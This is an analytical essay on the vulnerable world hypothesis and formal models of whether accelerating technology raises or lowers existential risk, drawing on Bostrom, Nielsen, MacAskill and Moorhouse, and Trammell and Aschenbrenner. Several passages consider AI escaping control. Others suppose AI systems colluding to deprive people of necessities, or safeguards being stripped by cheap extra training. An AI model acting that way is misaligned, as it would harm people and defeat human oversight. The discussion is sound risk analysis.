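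In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, extended the worry to newer technologies in a *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require mainly knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He also feared that the products of these technologies might copy themselves. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research.

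Von Neumann had already rejected general remedies. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he expected any search for automatically safe channels for progress to fail. He thought safety would have to depend on day-to-day judgement. He ended the essay with some hope, because humanity had come through similar tests before. The Institute for Advanced Study reprints this ending in *Of Historical Note*.

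### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), attributes humanity's survival so far to luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

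His main example is a version of history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, requiring only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard didn't know this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

If nuclear bombs could be made from materials like glass and batteries, as Bostrom imagines, Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep the secret without telling them what it was. A government might have banned physics research, but students shut out of their field would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments confiscate glass and batteries after the first few cities are destroyed, and use informers and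 police raids to find the rest. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is able to build another bomb.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

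1. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime that more than 99% of the population strongly condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries think their vital security is at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

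Bostrom defines "devastation" as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, for which he defines a separate, stricter version of the hypothesis. Someone could accept the ordinary version and still think humanity would recover.

He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is hard to test because it doesn't specify a date or a technology, so another safe century would be only slight evidence against it. The case for it therefore depends mostly on whether the particular routes to disaster are plausible.

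### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom describes four such routes, which he numbers in an unusual way.

| Type | What goes wrong | Imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives bring it about | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something hugely destructive | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
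| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, and it adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people devastate civilisation by accident | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" |

Type 1 depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

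Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from Type 1 by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows how many of them a future technology would require before it devastated civilisation. Suppose there are 10,000 such people and the number required could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. There are four such steps, and halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of a step. Cutting the 10,000 to 5,000 would therefore prevent disaster in only 0.3/4, or about 7.5%, of cases.

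In what Bostrom calls a Type 2a vulnerability, governments have reason to use a destructive technology even if their leaders are not fanatics. By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers had nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could strike first without suffering retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, Bostrom argues, each government would have feared that the other was about to strike, and would have had reason to go first.

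In Type 2b, no single person does much harm. Bostrom imagines an action that would save each person who took it a small share of their income, but would devastate civilisation if half the world's people took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of them. Even if people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only if the action saved them between 1% and 2%.

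Type 0 most closely resembles a real near miss. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it wouldn't. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb test would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

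Bostrom distinguishes this kind of bad luck from a reckless race. If the wartime scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb, he would mostly blame their incentives and call it Type 2a. A company that knowingly risks losing control of an AGI because a rival might build one first is in a similar position. The AGI account could therefore be one instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis, with unaligned AGI as the black ball, though Bostrom mentions AI here only as one of several technologies that might make a first strike attractive.

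### Surveillance and its critics

Bostrom doubts that people can avoid these dangers by giving up invention. Stopping it everywhere is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He supports differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that a defence exists before the weapon it stops. But this cannot help for long if no adequate defence is possible. He concludes that a general solution would require extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them.

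To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time, and if it flags something suspicious, an officer reviews it and can send the police. If the system cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. States might have to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, because only a week might pass between a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining how to kill millions with it.

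Bostrom lists many of the obvious liberal objections himself, though he doesn't try to weigh them against the benefits. A government could use surveillance meant to catch every terrorist to find every dissident as well. An intolerant majority could persecute people who now escape notice. People who know that everything they say is on record may say only what is safe. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way. Bostrom also quotes a warning that even if officials used cameras only with a warrant and scrupulously followed the law for many years, the cameras would still be there if someone malicious or panicked came to power.

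This objection concerns safety as well as liberty. A dictatorship that nobody can ever remove is an existential catastrophe, and the Panopticon would make one easier to create. Bostrom defines the devastation it is meant to prevent broadly enough to include events from which humanity would recover. This low threshold makes his hypothesis easier to believe but such a dangerous remedy harder to justify. He argues that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if the alternative were the occasional destruction of whole regions. They probably would, but frightened people might accept it even if it made the long-term future worse.

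Surveillance also does little against some types, because it is aimed mainly at Type 1. For Type 2a, Bostrom admits that stronger control at home could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Narrower measures are easier to defend. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. Bostrom recommends this too, but only as partial protection, because it works only against dangers people already know about.

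### Nielsen on power and control

Nielsen's 2025 talk on superintelligence begins with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a highly contagious, deadly virus and help release it. The model for this cult is Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits in Japan by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. They made the nerve gas sarin and tried several times to use chemical and biological weapons, killing dozens of people but far fewer than they hoped. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

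Developers can train their systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal with enormous benefits, whereas to decide which truths a system should withhold, people have to agree on where to draw the line, and armies or open-source programmers may draw it somewhere else. Removing the safeguards can also be cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent.

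Nielsen doesn't think people could solve this by pursuing only the safe parts of science. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern materials, computing and medicine, but also nuclear weapons. People couldn't have had those benefits without the knowledge that led to the weapons.

He concludes that the basic problem is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever wields it. A superintelligence that obeyed a cult could be as dangerous as one that obeyed nobody. He allows that AI could escape control, and he objects to being read as worried only about misuse. But he complains that too much attention to rogue AI has led people who find that scenario implausible to dismiss existential risk altogether, and has drawn others into alignment work that he thinks may backfire.

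In his 2024 essay, Nielsen calls a cheap, simple way to cause catastrophe a "recipe for ruin", and he points out that what counts as one depends on circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles would be less dangerous if someone had built an effective missile shield first. He allows that some recipes may be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented. Strictly speaking, only these are dangerous regardless of how fast technology develops. The danger of the others depends on the order of discoveries and on how long people have to prepare a defence.

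When a reader reposted Nielsen's talk on LessWrong, one good reply was that developers could align AI to a principle such as not creating technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have often seen such dangers early. They conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before they discovered fission, and scientists have already warned about mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. A superintelligence should be at least as good at foreseeing harm, and an aligned one could decline to cause it.

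But the nuclear case shows that foreseeing a danger isn't enough to prevent it. Szilard saw the danger, and after he and Einstein warned the American government, it built the bomb. An AI that refuses to do dangerous research also makes little difference if another equally capable one will. To keep people safe, the careful system would have to stop anyone from building careless ones, which means policing the world.

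Another reader of Nielsen's talk agreed and also argued that ordinary defences only delay the danger, while an aligned superintelligence could provide a lasting solution but would have to dissolve existing human institutions. A third reader suggested telling it to preserve those institutions and to intervene only against existential or near-existential risks. Both arrangements resemble Bostrom's remedy, with an AI doing the policing, so the liberal objection applies to whoever writes the AI's instructions.

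Even so, the reply weakens Nielsen's claim that control is not the fundamental issue. Even if a superintelligence could police dangerous research, people could use it that way only if they could control it. One reader noted that whether people can control superintelligence matters a great deal to what they should do about it, even though it may not matter much to whether superintelligence is dangerous.

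A different reply was that rogue AI would not need a new weapon to do catastrophic harm. If AI systems controlled ordinary robots all over the world and ran more and more of the infrastructure, they could one day all collude to deprive people of basic necessities, without anyone having discovered a recipe for ruin. The reader who suggested this expected Nielsen to answer that the AI is itself the dangerous technology, but thought that answer would stretch the vulnerable world hypothesis, which usually concerns technologies people can deploy with few resources.

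This is true of Nielsen's recipes and of Bostrom's Type 1, but Types 2a and 2b can involve superpowers or whole populations, so the scenario can fit Bostrom's hypothesis. It is still a good objection to Nielsen, because the outcome depends on whether people control the AI systems. The systems have power because people gave them ordinary jobs, and if they did what they were told, they would keep delivering food with that same power.

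### A century in a decade

According to von Neumann, faster technology had not yet overwhelmed people because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. People therefore used faster machines mainly to do bigger things in the same amount of time, so armies, businesses and states grew. By the 1950s these organizations were running out of room on Earth, and he thought they could no longer absorb further acceleration by growing. He feared that even a minor advance in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure.

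In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) also start from the fixed speed of human thought. They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925.

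In this version of history, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts reach the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believes that war has begun, the officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

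MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that harm comes from unequal acceleration, when technology speeds up and people don't. If everything sped up tenfold, including how fast people think and talk, history would take the same course. They compare unequal acceleration to a world where technology advances at its normal rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have about a tenth of the usual time to understand each development, discuss it and make rules for it. Institutions that run on fixed schedules fall behind in the same way when technology accelerates.

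The missile crisis is a slightly misleading example, because a century of inventions in a decade would not make every negotiation ten times shorter. Negotiators would still work at human speed and could often decide for themselves how long to wait. The paper's figure for nuclear close calls seems more realistic. If the century's close calls were squeezed into ten years, they would happen more than once a year. Leaders might have days to handle each crisis but little time to learn from it before the next.

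MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect research to speed up unevenly. Fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, would speed up more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. If designing a pathogen on a computer became much quicker but testing a vaccine on people did not, attackers would gain more than defenders.

These arguments do not include the claim that fast progress would be worse overall. Richer societies tend to spend more on safety, and AI could give leaders better advice and help rivals reach agreements. More time also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Bostrom notes that governments on both sides of the Cold War accepted for decades that nuclear war was a real danger, yet made only limited progress on disarmament. More time may not help countries cooperate if each has an incentive not to.

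### Problems that remain if AI obeys

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that could make the future much better or worse, depending on how people handle them. They take AI takeover seriously as one of these challenges, but they reject the view that everything depends on alignment. On that view, people lose control for good if alignment fails and can use AI to solve their other problems if it succeeds.

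Many of the challenges they list would remain even if AI were perfectly obedient. One deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and an obedient AI could help someone design and build them. A dictator with an automated army could copy its loyalty unchanged, so that his regime outlasted him. A country that got far enough ahead in space could dominate the others without attacking them, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output and the rest would be available to whoever could collect it.

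Other challenges are mainly ethical. If some AI systems have experiences that matter morally, people could mistreat them in vast numbers. Giving them political rights would create another problem, because "one AI instance, one vote" would give the most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Neither problem is obviously an existential risk, but laws and customs adopted in a hurry could last a very long time.

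MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems can be left for an aligned superintelligence to solve, but that other dangers may arrive before it does. There is less point in searching for drugs by hand now, for example, if AI will soon do it far better. But a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize power before a superintelligence exists. Even if later systems were much more capable and perfectly aligned, they would belong to that group.

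Some solutions also take years of human work, such as negotiating treaties, setting up institutions or replacing leaders. Others are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. A country that might lose could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once it has won, it has no such reason to share. But a deal to share works only if the loser can hold the winner to its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard. The argument about early power grabs requires only that AI becomes useful for seizing power before it becomes useful for preventing this, or that the wrong people get to use it first.

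### State collapse before superintelligence

In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short post for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond argues that governments may break down before superintelligence exists. Once AI is better than every human expert, he says, people can copy it into billions of artificial workers. The economy would then change about as much in "a couple months" as it did over 5,000 years of history, and states that developed in a slower world may collapse.

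Hammond bases the economic part on the Solow model, a standard account of growth in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling labour alone raises output by less, about 59% in a common version where output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), with K for capital and L for labour. Hammond recognises that capital would be the limit. But artificial workers also run on capital, in the form of chips and power plants, and people cannot build enough of these for billions of workers in two months. The change would probably take years, which is still very fast for a tax system or a court to adapt to.

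He also argues that governments would face superintelligence with institutions that the earlier upheaval had already damaged. If people mishandle superintelligence, he says, it will probably be because they mishandled the weaker AI that came before it. The catastrophe feared in the AGI account would then result from an earlier failure of governance.

Hammond's argument depends on the economy changing before superintelligence arrives. If a developer used its first expert-level systems mainly to improve AI instead of selling their work, superintelligence could arrive while most businesses and governments were still much as they are now. Hammond also doesn't explain how a state would collapse, and humanity might recover from such a collapse, as it might in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

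### With obedient AI, and without AGI

If some discoveries are dangerous at any speed, that danger would remain even if every AI system did what its operators wanted, because an obedient AI would help a cultist as readily as a doctor. It would not remain if people used obedient AI to prevent dangerous research and accepted the risks of giving someone that power. Dangers that come from speed would also remain. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, AI speeds up research by being good at what researchers ask it to do, so it causes the problem without opposing anyone. Making AI more reliable might make the problem worse, because people would then trust it with more of the work.

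If AGI never came, the outcome would be less clear. People would keep making discoveries, so a black ball could still turn up, but probably much later. Nielsen writes that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the risks of science and technology to future generations.

The argument from speed depends on AI even more. A tenfold acceleration would strain institutions whatever caused it, but only AGI seems likely to cause one. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, and without AI that can do researchers' work, the century of progress they describe happening in a decade would take about a century. Hammond's billions of artificial workers would have to outperform every human expert, which makes them AGI by the usual definition. He thinks, however, that AI could begin to overwhelm institutions without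 surpassing human level.

Narrower AI could cause some of the acceleration even without AGI. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that does little besides predict protein structures, has produced more than 200 million predictions. By some measures, determining those structures in laboratories would have taken millions of researcher-years. A ban on AGI that allowed tools like AlphaFold might still let biology advance much faster than the rules for governing it, even if physics and engineering continued at their old pace.

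## What formal models say about speeding technology up

If technology is advancing faster than governance, slowing all of it down seems like the cautious choice. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examines that idea by imagining a lever that changes how fast large-scale features of human life, such as technology and the economy, develop, while people still think, talk and age at the same rate. He asks whether someone who wants humanity to survive should use the lever to speed development up or slow it down.

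For Bostrom, whether to speed technology up depends on the kind of risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, every year that countries have nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of war. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from making a change and ends when the change is complete. He compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. State risk is a reason to speed up if a safer condition lies ahead, while transition risk is a reason to slow down only if people use the extra time to prepare.

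In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turn this argument into equations. They conclude that faster progress in all areas would usually make humanity more likely to survive, which is nearly the opposite of the acceleration picture.

### Less time at each dangerous level

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving a very short interval dt is 1 − δ dt. Multiplying these chances together for all the intervals gives

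Probability of survival = exp(−∫ δ dt)

The total hazard is the integral of the hazard rate over time. Suppose humanity faces a hazard of 0.2% a year for 200 years and is safe after that. The total hazard is 0.4, and the probability of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If history runs at twice the speed and the annual hazard stays the same, the dangerous period lasts 100 years, the total hazard falls to 0.2, and the probability of survival rises to 82%.

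The hazard doesn't have to be constant. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that the hazard depends only on A. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "technology" broadly, so a given level includes vaccines and ways of deterring war as well as weapons. If v(A) is the speed at which the world passes through level A, the time it spends there is dA/v(A), so

∫ δ dt = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator of the total hazard, so passing through any range of technology levels faster reduces the total, unless it is infinite. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. A permanent acceleration might make the total finite and survival possible.

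Acceleration can make some years more dangerous even as it lowers the total hazard, so people living through it could easily misjudge its effect. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for the first 100 years and 0.3% for the next 100, which again makes a total of 0.4. At double speed the second stage begins in year 50, so for the next 50 years people face three times the annual risk they would otherwise have faced, but the total hazard falls by half, to 0.2. Concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in slides on their work.

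Stopping altogether is the worst choice in this model because the hazard then continues forever. At an annual risk of 0.1%, the probability of survival is 37% after 1,000 years and less than 1% after 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be much lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

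Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge two limits to this argument. It gives a reason to hurry if a safe future exists, but no reason to believe that one does. It also covers only balanced acceleration, in which every protective law and invention arrives earlier along with the dangerous inventions.

### When safety keeps its own schedule

To show how the result can fail, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A × x. Here x stands for policies and tools that promote safety, and a lower x means less danger. It improves on a fixed schedule, x = (1 + t)^(−2), however fast technology moves. Technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, so a higher k means faster growth. The total hazard is then

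∫ (1 + t)^(k − 2) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

This equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and is infinite otherwise.

| Growth of technology | Total hazard | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (technology stands still) | 1 | 37% |
| k = 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| k = 0.75 | 4 | 2% |
| k = 1.5 | Infinite | 0% |

The units are arbitrary, so these percentages aren't estimates of real risk, but their order is the reverse of the earlier result. Standing still is the safest of the four because safety keeps improving while technology stays fixed. With k = 1.5, the hazard at time t is (1 + t)^(−0.5). This falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total hazard over time is infinite, which means a civilisation would be certain to destroy itself eventually even if it became safer every year.

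In this mathematical version of the acceleration picture, A is the technology, and x is the laws, institutions and habits that adapt more slowly. Reaching a given level of technology earlier means reaching it with weaker safeguards, so the danger no longer depends on that level alone. If safeguards instead improved in step with technology, x would depend on A, the hazard would again depend on A alone, and faster progress would again reduce the total risk. People on both sides can accept the mathematics. They disagree about the historical question of whether safeguards improve with time or with technology.

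Speeding up technology does not necessarily increase the total risk, even if institutions respond slowly. Suppose each of four inventions adds 0.5% a year to the hazard until governments have rules for it, and writing the rules takes ten years. Each invention then adds 0.05 to the total hazard, so the four together add 0.2 whether they arrive decades apart or all at once.

Now suppose governments can deal with only one invention at a time. If the inventions come ten years apart, each is dangerous for ten years, the total hazard is 0.2, and the probability of survival is 82%. If they come five years apart, a queue forms. The four inventions are then dangerous for 10, 15, 20 and 25 years, which raises the total hazard to 0.35 and lowers the probability of survival to 70%. The acceleration picture therefore depends on institutions with limited capacity, or on a timetable that doesn't respond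 to events, because a fixed delay isn't enough to support it.

### When the danger comes from each new invention

If the danger comes from introducing a technology rather than living with it, and each invention carries a fixed risk, as in the earlier example of 1,000 inventions, speed does not affect the chance of survival. With four inventions at 5% each, the probability of surviving them all is 0.95⁴, or 81%, at any pace, though stopping after the second would raise it to 90%. Bostrom's urn works this way if each ball carries its own fixed risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the same of two models by the economist Chad Jones, one of which treats research as Russian roulette.

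To allow for other cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to some power, here called z. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^z but halves the time, so it multiplies the total by 2^(z − 1). Without any change in policy, acceleration therefore increases the total risk only if z is greater than 1. For the four inventions, with 81% survival at normal speed, doubling the speed has these effects:

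| z | Total hazard multiplied by | Probability of survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 66% |

One reason z might exceed 1 is that people learn from accidents. If a laboratory starts its second dangerous experiment before it has understood what went wrong in the first, two experiments at once are riskier than two in a row. Dangers might also combine, as when a cyberattack disables hospitals during an epidemic. A value of z above 1 is another way to express the acceleration picture without requiring safety to follow a fixed schedule.

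People probably face both kinds of risk. If z is above 1, speeding up lowers the total hazard from state risk but raises the total from transition risk. If z = 2, and the totals at today's speed are a from state risk and b from transition risk, then the combined total at s times today's speed is a/s + b × s, which is lowest when s = √(a/b). If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the safest speed is twice today's. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, it is half today's. The safest speed is never zero, because a/s grows without limit as s approaches zero.

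In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), quotes that version and concludes that slowing down is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". This overstates the result, because a positive rate could still be much lower than today's, and the conditions are narrow only for someone who already believes that transition risk is small or that z is not much above 1.

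### Wealth and the demand for safety

The models so far simply assume a safe future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect one, based on how people's priorities change as they get richer. Economists describe pollution in a similar way with the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution first rises with income and then falls as people become willing to pay for clean air.

In this model, A is the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, so it rises as technology raises A and falls as people give up a larger share of consumption. A planner, who may care very little about the distant future, chooses x to maximize welfare over time.

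At first people are poor and extra consumption matters a great deal to them, so the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are richer, extra consumption adds little to their welfare, and they have better lives to lose. The planner then gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. If this is right, humanity is living through a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to give up the consumption needed to prevent it.

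Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same welfare. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and welfare approaches a ceiling. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate.

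They also run a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. None of this is a forecast, since they chose some of the numbers to match a well-known guess about today's risk and others to make the graph clear. But the simulation shows how gradual such a recovery could be. In the long run the hazard falls at a rate of

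((β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)) × growth rate of technology

With their values of α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and 2% growth, the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it would take about 170 years to halve.

A planner who responds well also makes speed less dangerous when the risk comes from new inventions. Once people have started giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration increases the total risk only if z exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula makes safety unusually cheap when experiments happen together. Monitoring sewage for new viruses can protect against two risky experiments as easily as one, but two laboratories need two sets of safety equipment.

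David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the time of perils will end, but he still doubts the argument, according to *Summary*, an account of his paper on the value of reducing existential risk. The early version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, linked risk to consumption. Thorstad thinks the growth of technology is a more plausible source of the most worrying risks. If so, he argues, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

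Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism. It does answer the criticism as Thorstad put it, because the hazard now rises directly with technology. But the optimistic result also requires β to be greater than α, which means people must always be able to reduce the hazard by holding their consumption constant and spending everything they gain from new technology on safety. If they can't, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero. Spending can greatly reduce the danger from epidemics, but it might do little against a cheap weapon that anyone could make at home. Aschenbrenner similarly warns in his 2020 paper that people may have no way to avoid an eventual catastrophe if a larger economy creates much more risk and research quickly becomes less productive.

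The other doubtful assumption is that there is a planner. In an online discussion of the 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that countries can spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. He thought that solving this problem could allow high consumption and very low risk, but that getting richer is not what matters most if countries can't solve it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise note that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling as people get richer.

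Rivalry between states seems to be the most important objection, because it doesn't obviously fade with wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, though they think it would have to be bad enough for long enough to outweigh a large benefit. They also insist that they aren't arguing against regulation. In their model, progress makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

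### What faster progress is worth

A change in speed can matter even if it doesn't affect whether humanity survives. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord imagines all progress, including in science, the economy and moral norms, happening one year earlier. He argues that whether this is good depends on what eventually ends humanity.

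Suppose the quality of life would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in humanity's last five years, which adds up to 15. If the end comes on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, bringing progress forward a year gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, or 20. If the end comes from something people invent, the invention also arrives a year earlier. That leaves 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 14, because people lose the year at quality 1 and gain no extra year at the end.

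This applies to transition risk. With the four inventions, going faster leaves the probability of survival at 81%, but in the other 19% of cases the catastrophe comes sooner and people lose the years in between. Ord doesn't say which ending is more likely, and he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He objects that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives but haven't shown whether it will also end them earlier.

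A reply to Ord, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, recommends speeding up progress because a civilisation that lasts until some outside event ends it probably achieves far more than one that destroys itself. The arithmetic above gives this some support. Moving progress forward gains 5 in the first case and loses only 1 in the second, so someone who thought the two equally likely would speed up. The reply concedes that self-destruction may be much more likely, which could reverse the conclusion, and that speeding up may itself make self-destruction more likely. The second concession weakens the case most, because a year's gain is tiny compared with the loss of the whole future.

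Jones's 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma* examines how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. According to a newsletter article, *AI acceleration*, he finds that people with a typical dislike of risk should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a year of life today is worth about four times what a person consumes in a year. With γ = 1, someone who considered only their own welfare would accept up to a 37% risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, the limit falls to 18%, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 20%, because further consumption adds so little to welfare. These limits are too high for humanity as a whole, since they give no weight to people not yet born.

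Jones identifies longer life as an exception. If AI doubled people's remaining years at the same quality, the same selfish person would break even at a 50% risk, because extra years don't lose their value as extra consumption does. The same γ that makes people unwilling to gamble on AI in Jones's models makes them willing to pay for safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The two conclusions are compatible because Jones asks when people should stop, and in his models the speed before that point does not affect the total risk.

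### AGI as a single step

In the AGI account, most of the risk comes from one transition, and the size of that risk depends on how much safety work people do beforehand. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued on LessWrong that faster economic growth was therefore probably bad. He thought building AI was easier to divide among many people and computers than making it safe, which required a long series of ideas, each depending on the last. Growth would pay for more people and computers but leave less time to develop those ideas.

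Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, replied that Yudkowsky had the effect backwards. If an economy grows but its population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do, step by step, work that several would have had to share, which helps the kind of research Yudkowsky was worried about.

Both arguments are about whether safety research speeds up along with everything else. To see how much this matters, suppose the transition to AGI would carry a 40% risk with no safety work, and every 20 years of safety work at today's pace halves that risk. Suppose also that AGI is 40 years away at today's pace. Until they get through the transition, people face a background hazard from other causes.

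| Speed of technology | Years until AGI | Risk from AGI | Survival with 0.1% a year background hazard | Survival with 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, with safety work at today's pace | 80 | 2.5% | 90% | 44% |
| Today's | 40 | 10% | 86% | 60% |
| Double, with safety work also doubled | 20 | 10% | 88% | 74% |
| Double, with safety work at today's pace | 20 | 20% | 78% | 65% |

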